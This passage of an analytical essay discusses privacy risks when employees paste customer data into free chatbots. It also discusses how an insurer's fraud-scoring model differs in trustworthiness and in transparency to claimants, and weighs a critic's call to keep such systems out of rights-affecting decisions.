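The survey also found that 82.2 percent used free versions, a figure that matters more for privacy. An employee who pastes a customer's medical certificate into a free chatbot has sent personal data outside the company, possibly without anyone there knowing. If the company has no official strategy, nobody may well have told her not to. This is a more immediate danger to the customer than disappointment with AI. Vivas was describing the use of unapproved tools, but in his quoted remarks he worried about the technology's reputation.

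The article doesn't make clear whether the 27 percent who cited ethics and privacy concerns are a share of all workers or only of those who don't use AI, so it is hard to know how widespread the worry is.

### Trust in results is not transparency

Vivas is talking about the trust a manager needs before acting on a model's output, and good testing can provide it. If Life Seguros tests its fraud model on thousands of old claims and it performs well, the insurer has grounds for relying on it, though the claimant may never learn that the model exists.

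Transparency would mean telling her that software had scored her claim, which information it used, and why the claim went to an analyst, so that she could correct a mistake. This is separate from accuracy, since a company could keep a very accurate model secret or publish every detail of a bad one.

Some critics doubt that transparency would be enough. Faliero pointed out that a company can be both transparent and insincere, and that even systems sold as fully open show only part of how they work, and not all of that is useful. She concluded that, since nobody can yet remove discrimination from these systems, they should not be used in decisions that affect people's rights, including in health, credit and consumer services. This would probably rule out Life Seguros's system. It would also slow payments for the 30 percent of claims that the system now settles by itself, and return every case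 to analysts, who have their own biases. A rule requiring the insurer to explain itself whenever it delays or refuses a claim seems a better place to start.

In the sources found, Vivas doesn't discuss whether people should be able to find out what a company's model concluded about them. He does want legislators and the public to understand AI in general, and he wants companies to be able to rely on it.
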